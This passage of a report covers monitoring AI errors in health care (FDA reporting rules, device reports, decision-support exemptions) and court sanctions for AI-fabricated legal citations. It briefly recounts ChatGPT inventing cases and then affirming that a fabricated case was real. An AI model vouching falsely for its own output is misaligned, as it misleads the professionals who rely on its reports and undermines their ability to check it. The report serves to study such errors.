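A single rerun proves little because outputs vary. In the methotrexate case, 6 of 50 reruns (12%) gave the wrong dose. If that is the true rate, one rerun would give a correct answer 88% of the time, and ten reruns would all be correct about 28% of the time. An investigator who stopped there might wrongly clear the assistant. Even fifty correct answers in a row would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, an alarming rate for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

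Lopez and colleagues set the temperature to zero for their own models, which makes outputs more consistent but doesn't guarantee identical text. Small differences in how a server groups and rounds its calculations can change one word, which can then change the rest of the text. The investigator may also be unable to recreate the original conditions if the developer has retired the model or the clinic has corrected its guideline.

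A rerun also tests only part of what happened between the prompt and the patient's illness. Reviewers of the report have to ask whether the daily methotrexate made the man ill and whether the assistant's answer led the doctor to prescribe it. The Naranjo scale suits the first question. For the second, a stored copy of the answer is better evidence than any rerun because it shows what the doctor saw. Neither the copy nor a rerun can show whether she would have written "daily" anyway.

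### The FDA's new system

The pharmacist could send the report to the FDA, whose drug safety database accepts medication errors as well as adverse reactions and codes both in MedDRA. But the format is built around medicines, so methotrexate would have its own fields while the assistant would probably appear only in the written account, where an analyst would have to search for it.

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to bring its reports together. The agency had been handling about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which cost roughly $37 million a year. AEMS first replaced the drug database FAERS and two databases on animal drugs and foods. It also displays reports from VAERS, the vaccine database, although the Association of Immunization Managers notes that the VAERS website and reporting requirements stayed the same. The public can now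 see new reports in real time instead of every quarter.

Faster publication doesn't make the reports more reliable. CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, noted in *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* that it was unclear how anyone would check the reports' credibility. The FDA warns that AEMS contains duplicates and unverified claims, and that nobody can use the reports to calculate how often a reaction occurs.

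It is unclear whether the FDA has finished moving medical device reports into AEMS. The agency missed its target of the end of May 2026 and rescheduled the switch for 27 July, after a five-day outage (FDA, *eMDR System Enhancements*). On 18 August The Capitol Forum, a news service, published an analysis of July's device reports that still used the old database, MAUDE. *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA's list of device announcements, mentions no completed move between August and late November, though some of its dates are blank.

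AEMS uses AI to digitise reports and black out private details. Researchers are also testing language models on harder tasks, partly because the FDA received more than two million drug reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011. Lopez and colleagues divided the Naranjo assessment among four AI agents, which searched the literature, checked drug labels and reasoned about the case. A human assessor then turned the agents' reasoning into scores. The final category matched the experts' for 79.4% of 1,562 drug-event pairs.

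The agents' help was less convincing in judging whether something else could have caused the event. Agreement was 85.4%, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.269, where 1 is perfect agreement. The assessor who scored the agents' work also seems to have drafted the experts' scores, which may have inflated the agreement.

Such agents may help regulators keep up with drug reports, but they do not monitor the models that doctors use. An agency could automate its review of every drug report and still not know how often AI assistants recommend the wrong dose. The agents would need monitoring too, since one that overlooked another possible cause of a patient's symptoms could make a safe drug look dangerous.

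### Pharmacovigilance for algorithms

In 2021 the physician Peter Embi proposed the name "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the effects of algorithms in health care, by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drug safety. Several later proposals share this aim but differ on how much to rely on people noticing errors.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) stays closest to drug safety monitoring and relies on individual reports. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) instead proposes MedLog, a standard record of every use of a model. In a New York deployment, monitoring across 2,914,264 records showed that a model performed worse during severe weather, which tests before release had not shown. A log like this would provide the total number of uses, the denominator that drug reports lack, and most of the information needed for the methotrexate form.

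It would not, however, reveal most of the errors that language models make. The New York monitoring had outcomes to compare with the predictions, so it also checked calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match what happens. A log of an AI scribe's work would contain the note with the missing allergy, but nothing to show that the note was wrong. Reports and logs therefore work best together. A pharmacist's report identifies the wrong answer, and the log shows how the software produced it and how many similar answers it gave.

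*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticizes current monitoring as mostly manual, sporadic and reactive, and calls for regular statistical tests. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Most tools on the FDA's list are not language models, but the low percentage is some evidence that few vendors will set up surveillance unless required to.

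Agreeing on who is responsible may be harder than agreeing on the form. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers monitor changes in a model's behaviour while the organisations that adopt it check its safety in clinical work. In the methotrexate case, though, the developer might see no change in the model, and the clinic might see only a single prescribing error. The paper acknowledges that monitoring could be limited when separate organisations hold the data. Drug law addresses this by requiring the company that sells a medicine to collect reports about it from anyone and pass on the serious ones. Without a similar duty for AI vendors, the pharmacist's completed form might never reach anyone who could compare it with others.

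## Medical device reporting and the clinical AI it leaves out

The United States already imposes such a duty on companies that make medical devices. A manufacturer has to tell the FDA when its product may have killed or seriously injured someone, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Most AI scribes and prescribing assistants are not legally medical devices, so this duty does not apply to their vendors. Even if it did, the reports the FDA receives about other AI products suggest that the system would have trouble with language models.

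### Who has to report, and how quickly

The duties come from Part 803 of the FDA's regulations. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists them by type of reporter:

| Reporter | Event | Recipient | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that calls for action to prevent substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has asked about | FDA | 5 working days |
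| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction, as above | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Hospitals must also send the FDA a summary of these reports each January. They may report malfunctions but don't have to. Doctors' offices have no duties under *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, because its definition of a facility excludes them. This would be a serious gap for AI scribes, which have spread fastest in outpatient care.

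A serious injury is one that threatens the patient's life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. This definition is narrower than the one for drugs, where any hospital admission is enough. A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended, which includes meeting every claim on the product's label. Part 803 also lists user error among the ways a device can contribute to an injury, so a doctor's misuse of a device doesn't excuse the manufacturer from reporting. The manufacturer need not report if a qualified person, such as a physician or biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that the device played no part.

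If the assistant that recommended daily methotrexate were a device, the hospital would have ten working days to tell the vendor about the patient's life-threatening low blood counts, and the vendor would then have 30 calendar days to tell the FDA. The FDA might not learn of the case until about six weeks after the hospital recognised it. If a pharmacist had stopped the prescription in time, the hospital would not have had to tell anyone. The vendor would probably have had to report a malfunction, but only if someone had chosen to tell the vendor.

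European deadlines are shorter. Manufacturers in the EU have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. Great Britain has applied the same limits since June 2025. Both also require manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. Part 803 mentions trend analysis only as one way a manufacturer might discover an urgent danger.

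Manufacturers send many device reports to the FDA late. Everhart and colleagues (BMJ, 2025) examined about 4.4 million reports sent between September 2019 and the end of 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days, while 9% took more than six months. Roughly 15% lacked usable dates, so the true share of late reports could be higher. These figures cover devices of every kind, most of which contain no AI.

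### What the reports on AI devices contain

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE, which it has been trying to move into its new AEMS platform. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched MAUDE for reports on AI devices that reached the market between 2010 and 2023. They started from the FDA's list of about 950 devices and compiled a dataset of 823 devices and 943 reports, an average of just over one report per device.

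Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One is a laboratory system from bioMérieux that identifies microbes in patients' samples, and the other is DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which works with a phone app. Neither works anything like an AI scribe. According to the article's text, fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports, but its own table contradicts this, with the four most reported product types accounting for 82%. Babic and colleagues caution against concluding that the two products are worse than the rest. Nobody knows how often people used each device, and the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

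The categories of death, injury and malfunction are not much help either. Both reports filed as deaths concerned the glucose monitor, but neither contained any evidence that the monitor had been involved. A false reading from an expired test strip was recorded as a malfunction. HeartFlow's software gave a patient a reassuring heart result that a later scan showed was wrong. HeartFlow filed this as an injury and then traced the mistake to an analyst. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts, which could kill someone if it happened again.

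Babic and colleagues treat several of these as misclassified and want independent investigators to examine deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. This seems unwise because it would delay the warning. HeartFlow was probably right to report, since Part 803 covers any event in which a device may have been a factor. Problems arise when researchers count reports by category without reading the accounts in them.

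Many reports also lack basic facts:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% figure is closer to 65% based on the counts in the article, still well above the figure for other devices. Location is missing from almost all reports, whether or not the device uses AI, but the omission does more damage for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients. An analyst who doesn't know where the errors happened can't spot this. Manufacturers can't always supply the missing details. DarioHealth wrote in one report that the user had refused to help it troubleshoot.

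An earlier review was no more encouraging. In 2024, Handley and colleagues, including Ratwani of MedStar, examined 429 reports on AI devices and judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events (25%). Another 148 reports (34%) contained too little information to tell.

Babic and colleagues also cite research on 266 reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that problems with how people used AI devices were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the devices themselves. These usage problems made up 7% of the reports. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 reports, many of which described mechanical faults such as parts that broke or moved unexpectedly. Errors by an algorithm were the main problem in only 25 of the 266. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, while hospitals and other facilities filed 11.

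Even the number of reports on AI devices is uncertain. Another attempt to match AI devices to MAUDE reports covered 691 devices cleared by July 2023 and found 489 reports, about half as many as Babic and colleagues found. Only 36 of the devices had any. Wang and Magrabi (2025), in *Applying large language models to AI safety*, explain that the FDA receives millions of reports a year and that it is often unclear which devices contain AI, so researchers have to check by hand. They are testing a language model that could do this check.

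When AI is added to an existing product, reports from before and after the change can be compared. Reuters' special report *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a navigation system for sinus surgery that gained a machine-learning algorithm in 2021. The system had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. A rise in reports after the change would be only a signal, since more surgeons may have been using the system and news of the AI may have made them quicker to suspect it.

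### Errors that don't look like malfunctions

A device report describes one event that happened to one patient. This works well for a cracked casing or a monitor that fails to sound its alarm, but less well for software that can give a wrong answer when nothing has broken.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of a disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. This result alone doesn't show a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives the same 80% to a hundred patients and only 30 have the disease, its predictions are clearly wrong. But someone has to look at all hundred together to see this, and a doctor who sees only a few of them has no event to report.

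A slightly wrong recommendation causes the same difficulty. Suppose an update makes an AI assistant recommend a scan for 8% of patients with a persistent cough, down from 10%. Among 10,000 such patients, 200 fewer will get a scan. If one in 20 of those has cancer, ten people will be diagnosed late. Yet each decision not to scan is defensible, and a doctor who sees one such patient a week won't notice a change. An analyst would need to compare about 3,200 patients from before the update with as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

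Performance can also drift when the software stays the same. The mix of patients may change, as when a hospital uses a product developed with younger men on older ones. Or the relationship between symptoms and disease may change, so that a pattern that used to be harmless no longer is. Babic and colleagues point out that neither change counts as an adverse event, so there is no way to report it. They add that the software may treat two medically alike people differently, a fault that an analyst can find only by comparing patients. They imagine a skin cancer detector that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin and so raises more false alarms for pale people.

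The codes for describing a problem reflect the system's origins in hardware. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched 903 AI devices to MAUDE and sorted the reports into 27 broad international categories of device problem, one of which specifically covers software. An analyst could file a missing allergy, an invented examination and a frozen screen under that one category, so would learn little from its total.

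People can also come to harm when software works as designed. Five of the 266 earlier reports came from people whose home heart monitor had shown a normal rhythm while they were having a heart attack. The monitor checks for irregular rhythms and cannot detect heart attacks, so the manufacturer attributed the events to user error. One user had delayed going to hospital because of the result. This kind of mistake is easier to make with a language model than with a heart monitor, because the model will answer almost any question, including those its vendor never tested.

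Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed a model's training data or if the conditions of its use have changed. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results and how well the product works for different groups. Another proposal is a label, like the nutrition label on food, that tells hospitals which patients' data the developers used to train and test the product. A hospital in California could then see that a product had been tested only on middle-aged white men in New York.

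These updates would cover much of what malfunction reports leave out, but they depend on the manufacturer knowing that something has changed. Babic and colleagues accept that the patient mix can shift without the manufacturer's knowledge. If a product is built on another company's foundation model, that model could change too, and the manufacturer might not find out until customers complained.

### Which software counts as a device

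All of this applies only to software that is legally a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software, meaning software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a product has to meet four conditions to qualify:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or sensors.
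2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA used to treat software that gave only one recommendation as failing the third condition. In January 2026, it said it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such a product may still legally be a device, but its vendor can sell it without clearance and, in practice, without reporting injuries to the FDA. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency did not define "clinically appropriate", which leaves vendors some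 room to decide for themselves. Still, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA kept its overall approach.

Small differences in what a product does can change how the FDA regulates it. The FDA will not enforce device rules for software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a suggested diagnosis, if a professional reviews it. If the software also examines the scan, it is regulated as a device. The new policy covers software that estimates a patient's general risk of a heart attack or stroke, but not software that predicts one within the next 24 hours. Doctors have little time to question a recommendation in an emergency, and the FDA warns that people then rely too much on automated suggestions.

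The boundary depends on a product's purpose, not its technology, as the consultancy Hardian Health points out in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. For language models, it works out roughly like this:

| Product | Probable status in the US | Vendor must report injuries to the FDA? |
|---|---|---|
| AI scribe that drafts a note | Not a device | No |
| Tool that finds and summarises research or guidelines for doctors | Not a device | No |
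| Assistant that lists treatment options and shows their basis | Not a device | No |
| Assistant that gives the one appropriate option and shows its basis | FDA does not enforce device rules | Not in practice |
| General chatbot that a doctor asks about a dose | Usually not a device, because the company doesn't sell it for that purpose | No |
| Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device | Yes |
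| Chatbot sold to help patients adjust their insulin | Device | Yes |

The reporting rule therefore doesn't cover the products that doctors use most. Physicians in the American Medical Association survey most often used AI to summarise research, and a tool that does only this is not a device. A scribe generally isn't one either, because it records what happened in a consultation and doesn't recommend treatment. *FDA in the wild*, an anonymous website that searches the FDA's clearance data, found no clearance for Abridge or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, two widely used scribes. An anonymous site is weak evidence, but the FDA's guidance supports the same conclusion, listing software that helps assemble discharge papers as an example of a product that can fall outside the definition of a device.

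Other regulators differ on which software counts as a medical device. NHS England's guidance of April 2025 treats software that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation as likely to be a medical device. An error in a note can hurt a patient as badly as an error in a recommendation.

Under the new policy, if the methotrexate assistant shows its source to a doctor who has time to check it, the vendor could argue that weekly dosing is the only appropriate option and that the FDA therefore does not intend to enforce device rules against the assistant. When the assistant recommends a daily dose instead, the pharmacist can send the FDA a voluntary report, but the vendor has no enforceable duty to pass on what it knows or to look for similar cases.

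The exclusion assumes that a doctor who can check a recommendation will catch its errors. In the simulated messaging study, physicians could see the patient's message but still missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Good explanations might help them catch more errors. The FDA recommends, but does not require, that vendors describe in plain language how they developed and tested their software and what data they used. However, a vendor that rents its model may not know what data the developer trained it on.

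Clearance costs money and takes time, which is a reason to leave such tools outside device law. A hospital would gain little from delaying software that merely finds the right page in a guideline. But Congress could ask vendors of decision support tools and scribes to report serious injuries without requiring them to get clearance.

### The first cleared products

The FDA has authorised at least one device that uses a language model. It cleared UpDoc, a prescription product that helps adults manage their insulin, on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). UpDoc's maker announced the clearance six months later. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that the company calls it the first software device to use language models that talk to patients.

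IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* explains that UpDoc's language model talks to the patient and records her blood glucose, meals and symptoms. A separate part of the software then applies dosing instructions that a physician has set, so the language model does not choose the dose. But if a patient says her glucose is 90 and the model records 190, the dosing software may recommend too much insulin even though it follows the physician's instructions perfectly. Because UpDoc is a device, the company would have to report a resulting serious injury to the FDA. An investigator would need both the conversation and the dosing record to find the cause.

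The studies of MAUDE can't show whether anyone has reported such an error, because their data end before UpDoc's clearance. The product was only entering its first health systems in June 2026, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence of safety.

It is also hard to tell how many other devices contain language models. The FDA has authorised just over 1,500 AI devices, according to Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that the agency will explore ways to tag those built on foundation models, including language models. Without tags, an analyst would have to identify these devices before collecting every report on them. The agency is also reconsidering how to judge their risk. Its August 2026 discussion paper ties risk partly to how strongly a product steers its user, according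 to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026).

### ECRI's reporting network

Hospitals can also send reports to ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on patient safety and has long run a network for reporting problems with medical devices. In November 2026 its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that ECRI had extended the network to AI and had begun to receive reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He said this at an industry conference, so it is still unclear how many reports have arrived and what they concern.

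A voluntary network does not have to follow the legal definition of a device. It could accept a doctor's office's report about an AI scribe, even though Part 803 covers neither the office nor the scribe, and compare it with reports from elsewhere. But the network would still depend on someone noticing an error, such as an allergy missing from a note, and suspecting the scribe.

Schabacker also said that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part and aims to measure how devices perform over time, which could reveal gradual changes that individual reports miss. He gave no timetable or budget and named no hospitals. Because the contract concerns AI-enabled devices, it may not cover scribes. He also questioned how much protection human review offers, giving the example of a clinician who only glances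 at an X-ray that AI has already interpreted. He argued that a hospital relying on such a review should audit how often it catches serious errors.

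## Court sanctions for fabricated citations

In law, the closest equivalent to a device report is a judge's ruling on a fabricated citation. These rulings are public, and judges often explain in them how the false citation got into the brief. But their purpose is to address a lawyer's conduct, so they usually contain less information about the software.

### One invented case, from filing to fine

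The best-known fabricated citation is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. In early 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, was representing Roberto Mata, who said that a serving cart had injured his knee on an Avianca flight. Schwartz needed precedents to stop the court from dismissing the claim. His research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT, which produced *Varghese* and at least five other decisions that did not exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief.

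Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases, and Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. Mata's lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written, with more false citations, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of such rulings. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it had answered yes.

Castel then issued an order to show cause in *Mata v. Avianca*, which required the lawyers to explain why the court should not punish them. In June 2023, he fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they continued to stand by the cases after others had questioned whether the cases were real.

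The court imposed the fine under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By signing a brief, a lawyer certifies that she has made reasonable inquiries and that her claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Invented decisions are not existing law, so they cannot provide that support. The duty falls on whoever signs, so LoDuca was responsible even though Schwartz had done the research.

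### Who notices the false citation

Opposing parties find many false citations, as in *Mata*, but not always quickly. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the plaintiffs' lawyers cited two nonexistent cases in a brief of 31 January 2025, according to *Oregon AI Sanction*, a guide from Vaquill AI, which sells legal data. The defendants pointed them out nine weeks later and suggested that AI might have hallucinated them. On the same day, the plaintiffs filed a second brief with seven more, and in May they filed a third with another six.

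Readers can prove some citation errors just by looking at the cited decision. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the department's lawyer cited pages 295 and 296 of a decision that ends on page 295. His opponent had flagged problems with his citations, and the court ordered him to respond.

Judges and their staff also find false citations themselves. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noticed problems when it first reviewed the briefs in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), a dispute over a city fireworks show. Judge Bush's opinion lists more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact, leaving out anything that might have been a typing error. Some judges now expect opposing lawyers to check for fake citations too. Currier (2026) quotes an ABA Journal report that courts have admonished lawyers for failing to identify and report fake citations in the other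 side's filings.

A false citation can become part of a court's decision when both the opponent and the judge miss it. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two nonexistent cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the state's Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. Judges can also introduce false material. Charlotin lists a November 2025 decision in which Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order containing two false quotations from case law, apparently generated by AI.

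*Varghese* was close to a near miss, since Castel never relied on it, although Avianca's lawyers had to spend time looking for it. The Georgia order was an adverse event, because a court had decided a case based on invented law. The order would probably have stood if the wife had not appealed.

### What the lawyers tell the court

The show-cause order in *Whiting* resembled an incident report form. The court told the two lawyers to explain why it should not sanction them and to supply copies of every case they cited, with the quoted passages highlighted. They also had to name who wrote the briefs, disclose any ghostwriting or use of generative AI, and describe how they had checked the citations. The court did not ask for the prompts or software versions, which an engineer would need to find the fault.

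The lawyers answered none of these questions. They argued that the order was void because no judge had signed it and that the court meant to harass them. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the ruling therefore does not establish whether AI was involved.

A lawyer in another Oregon case, *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission*, gave a much more useful answer. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* reports that his office had a policy against using AI for research or drafting, but used it to outline the arguments. When his staff found few supporting cases on Westlaw and Lexis, they tried ordinary search engines, found what looked like a legitimate legal analysis, and copied its citations into the brief.

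Something similar seems to have happened to a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an invented case in the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search. The judges called her explanation of how she came to rely on it "unsatisfactory". A ban on chatbots would not have prevented either error, because search engines now show AI-written text to people who did not ask for it.

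Lawyers who admit a mistake may still fail to correct it. In *Couvrette*, the plaintiffs' amended briefs deleted the nonexistent cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The judge called this an attempted cover-up. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Such corrections can make errors harder to check, because an opponent has nothing to look up when a false statement has no citation.

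A prompt admission can be enough to avoid punishment. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), published in the Washington State Bar's NWSidebar, reports that a law firm in *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* acknowledged two false citations and took remedial steps that satisfied the court. The case was heard in the same federal district as *Couvrette*.

### Penalties and professional discipline

Rule 11 gives trial judges a wide choice of penalties, including fines, the opponent's legal fees and compulsory training. Appeals courts have fewer options. Rule 38 of the appellate rules lets them award costs and damages, including legal fees, against someone who brings a frivolous appeal, even if the lawyer did not mean it to be frivolous. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit considered that too little, so it also used its inherent power to protect its own proceedings, which requires bad faith. Bush reasoned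 that any competent lawyer would know that an argument resting on invented cases had no merit, and that the two lawyers had tried to force a result the law did not allow. Their refusal to explain also counted against them. Each had to pay the court $15,000, and together they owed their opponents' full legal fees for the appeal and double costs.

Oregon's state appeals court struck out a brief on its own initiative after finding invented cases in it. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (2025), an opinion by Lagesen, the court then set fines of $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. The federal judge in *Couvrette* used the same amounts to fine the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, $15,500 for 15 false citations and eight false quotations.

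The rest of the $110,204.38 penalty in *Couvrette* is the defendants' legal fees. Brigandi owes 85% of them. Timothy Murphy, the local lawyer who sponsored his appearance in Oregon, owes the other 15%, although he did not write or sign the briefs. The judge held that Murphy had wilfully broken a local rule by exercising no oversight. The judge also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims permanently, partly because of evidence that one of them had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. Vaquill AI reports that Brigandi had not paid the fine by June 2026 and told the court in July that he had never used AI.

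A court can also refer a lawyer to her licensing regulator, as the *Couvrette* judge did by sending his order to the Oregon State Bar. The regulator then decides separately whether to discipline her. In 2023, Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. Crabill had discovered his false citations before a hearing but did not alert the court, and he then blamed a legal intern.

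Outcomes in other courts range from public apologies to lost fees. The Canadian figure below comes from Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026), which quotes an expert calling it the highest from any Canadian court or tribunal. Vaquill AI describes the American case, and Charlotin lists the others.

| Country and date | Who relied on false material | Outcome |
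|---|---|---|
| United States, June 2026 (*Lnu v. Blanche*) | Lawyers | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from practising before the Ninth Circuit |
| Canada, June 2026 | Lawyer | C$31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario |
| United Kingdom, November 2025 (*Munir*) | Lawyer | Referral to the professional regulator |
| Qatar, November 2025 (*Sheppard v Jillion*) | Lawyer | Finding of contempt, an apology and publication of the judgment |
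| Germany, November 2025 | Expert witness | Fee cut to nothing |
| Israel, January 2026 (*Alami Nature Electricity*) | Lawyer for the winning side | No recovery of legal costs |
| Colombia, November 2025 | Judge | Order quashed |

Most penalties are much smaller than the one in *Couvrette*. Vaquill AI downloaded Charlotin's data in October 2026 and found 587 US entries involving lawyers. Only 158 recorded a sum above $1, and the median of those sums was $3,000. A professional sanction was recorded in 116 entries. Many of the others ended with a warning or an order to show cause.

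### Charlotin's database as surveillance data

Charlotin started his database in April 2025, when he noticed how little data existed on hallucinations in court. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

He includes a ruling if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes an exception for some rulings in which nobody confirmed that AI was used. He does not try to track every false citation or every use of AI in court.

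The database counts rulings, so its total is a poor measure of the number of errors. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida lawyer's filings contained at least 46 hallucinations, yet they can add just one entry, the same as a single misquoted case. Errors that a lawyer corrects early may add none, because a judge may never write about them. Under Rule 11, an opponent who wants sanctions must normally give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing before asking the court to impose them.

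Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 rulings in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The total reached 1,455 by 17 May 2026, 2,184 by 10 October and 2,334 by 23 November.

Most entries concern people without lawyers. Of the 1,492 US entries in October, Vaquill AI counted 885 (59%) involving people who represented themselves and 587 (39%) involving lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally classifies 64% of his UK entries as involving people who represented themselves, 18% as involving lawyers, and 18% as mixed or unclear. Lee warns that such shares do not show which group makes more errors. That comparison would require knowing how many filings each group drafted with AI, and whether judges check filings from people without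 lawyers more closely.

Counts also depend on what researchers look for. Lee's 100 entries cover the whole UK since early 2025 and include suspected and disputed cases. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. That count also includes problems other than false citations. In one case, a police officer had told Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement and make it a tear-jerker.

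### Why the numbers rise and fall

As with hospital reports, the number of rulings can rise even while the tools improve. If lawyers file twice as many briefs drafted with AI, better models halve the error rate, and more careful opponents double the share of errors that end in a ruling, the database will gain entries twice as fast.

AI use has certainly grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Checking has probably increased too, because judges now criticise lawyers for missing an opponent's false citations. Charlotin has also built an automated reference checker. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court had not determined whether a brief contained hallucinations, so Charlotin ran the checker on it and found at least two. Such active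 surveillance can add errors to the record that no judge has confirmed.

Error rates are harder to judge, since false citations did not become steadily rarer across older free versions of ChatGPT.

The rise in cases appears to have stopped in 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes this change mostly to better models and tools.

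Some of this fall may disappear as he finds more cases. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but the database grew by about 1,620 entries between late December 2025 and late November 2026. If the quarters refer to the dates of the rulings, about 230 of the new entries, or one in seven, concern rulings from before 2026. Researchers will probably find more rulings from recent months too, which would raise the counts for the latest quarters. The second quarter has had longer to accumulate entries than the third, but its drop from the first is small enough that late additions could erase it. Judges may also have grown used to false citations and stopped discussing some of them in their rulings.

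Charlotin doubts that hallucinations are a major problem and told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 US entries with some 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, which gives about one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. The rate among briefs written with AI must be higher, though these figures don't show by how much. The 40 million cases include ones in which nobody used AI and many, such as uncontested debt claims, in which nobody filed a legal argument, while the 955 entries leave out every false citation that went unnoticed.

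### Whether the vendor finds out

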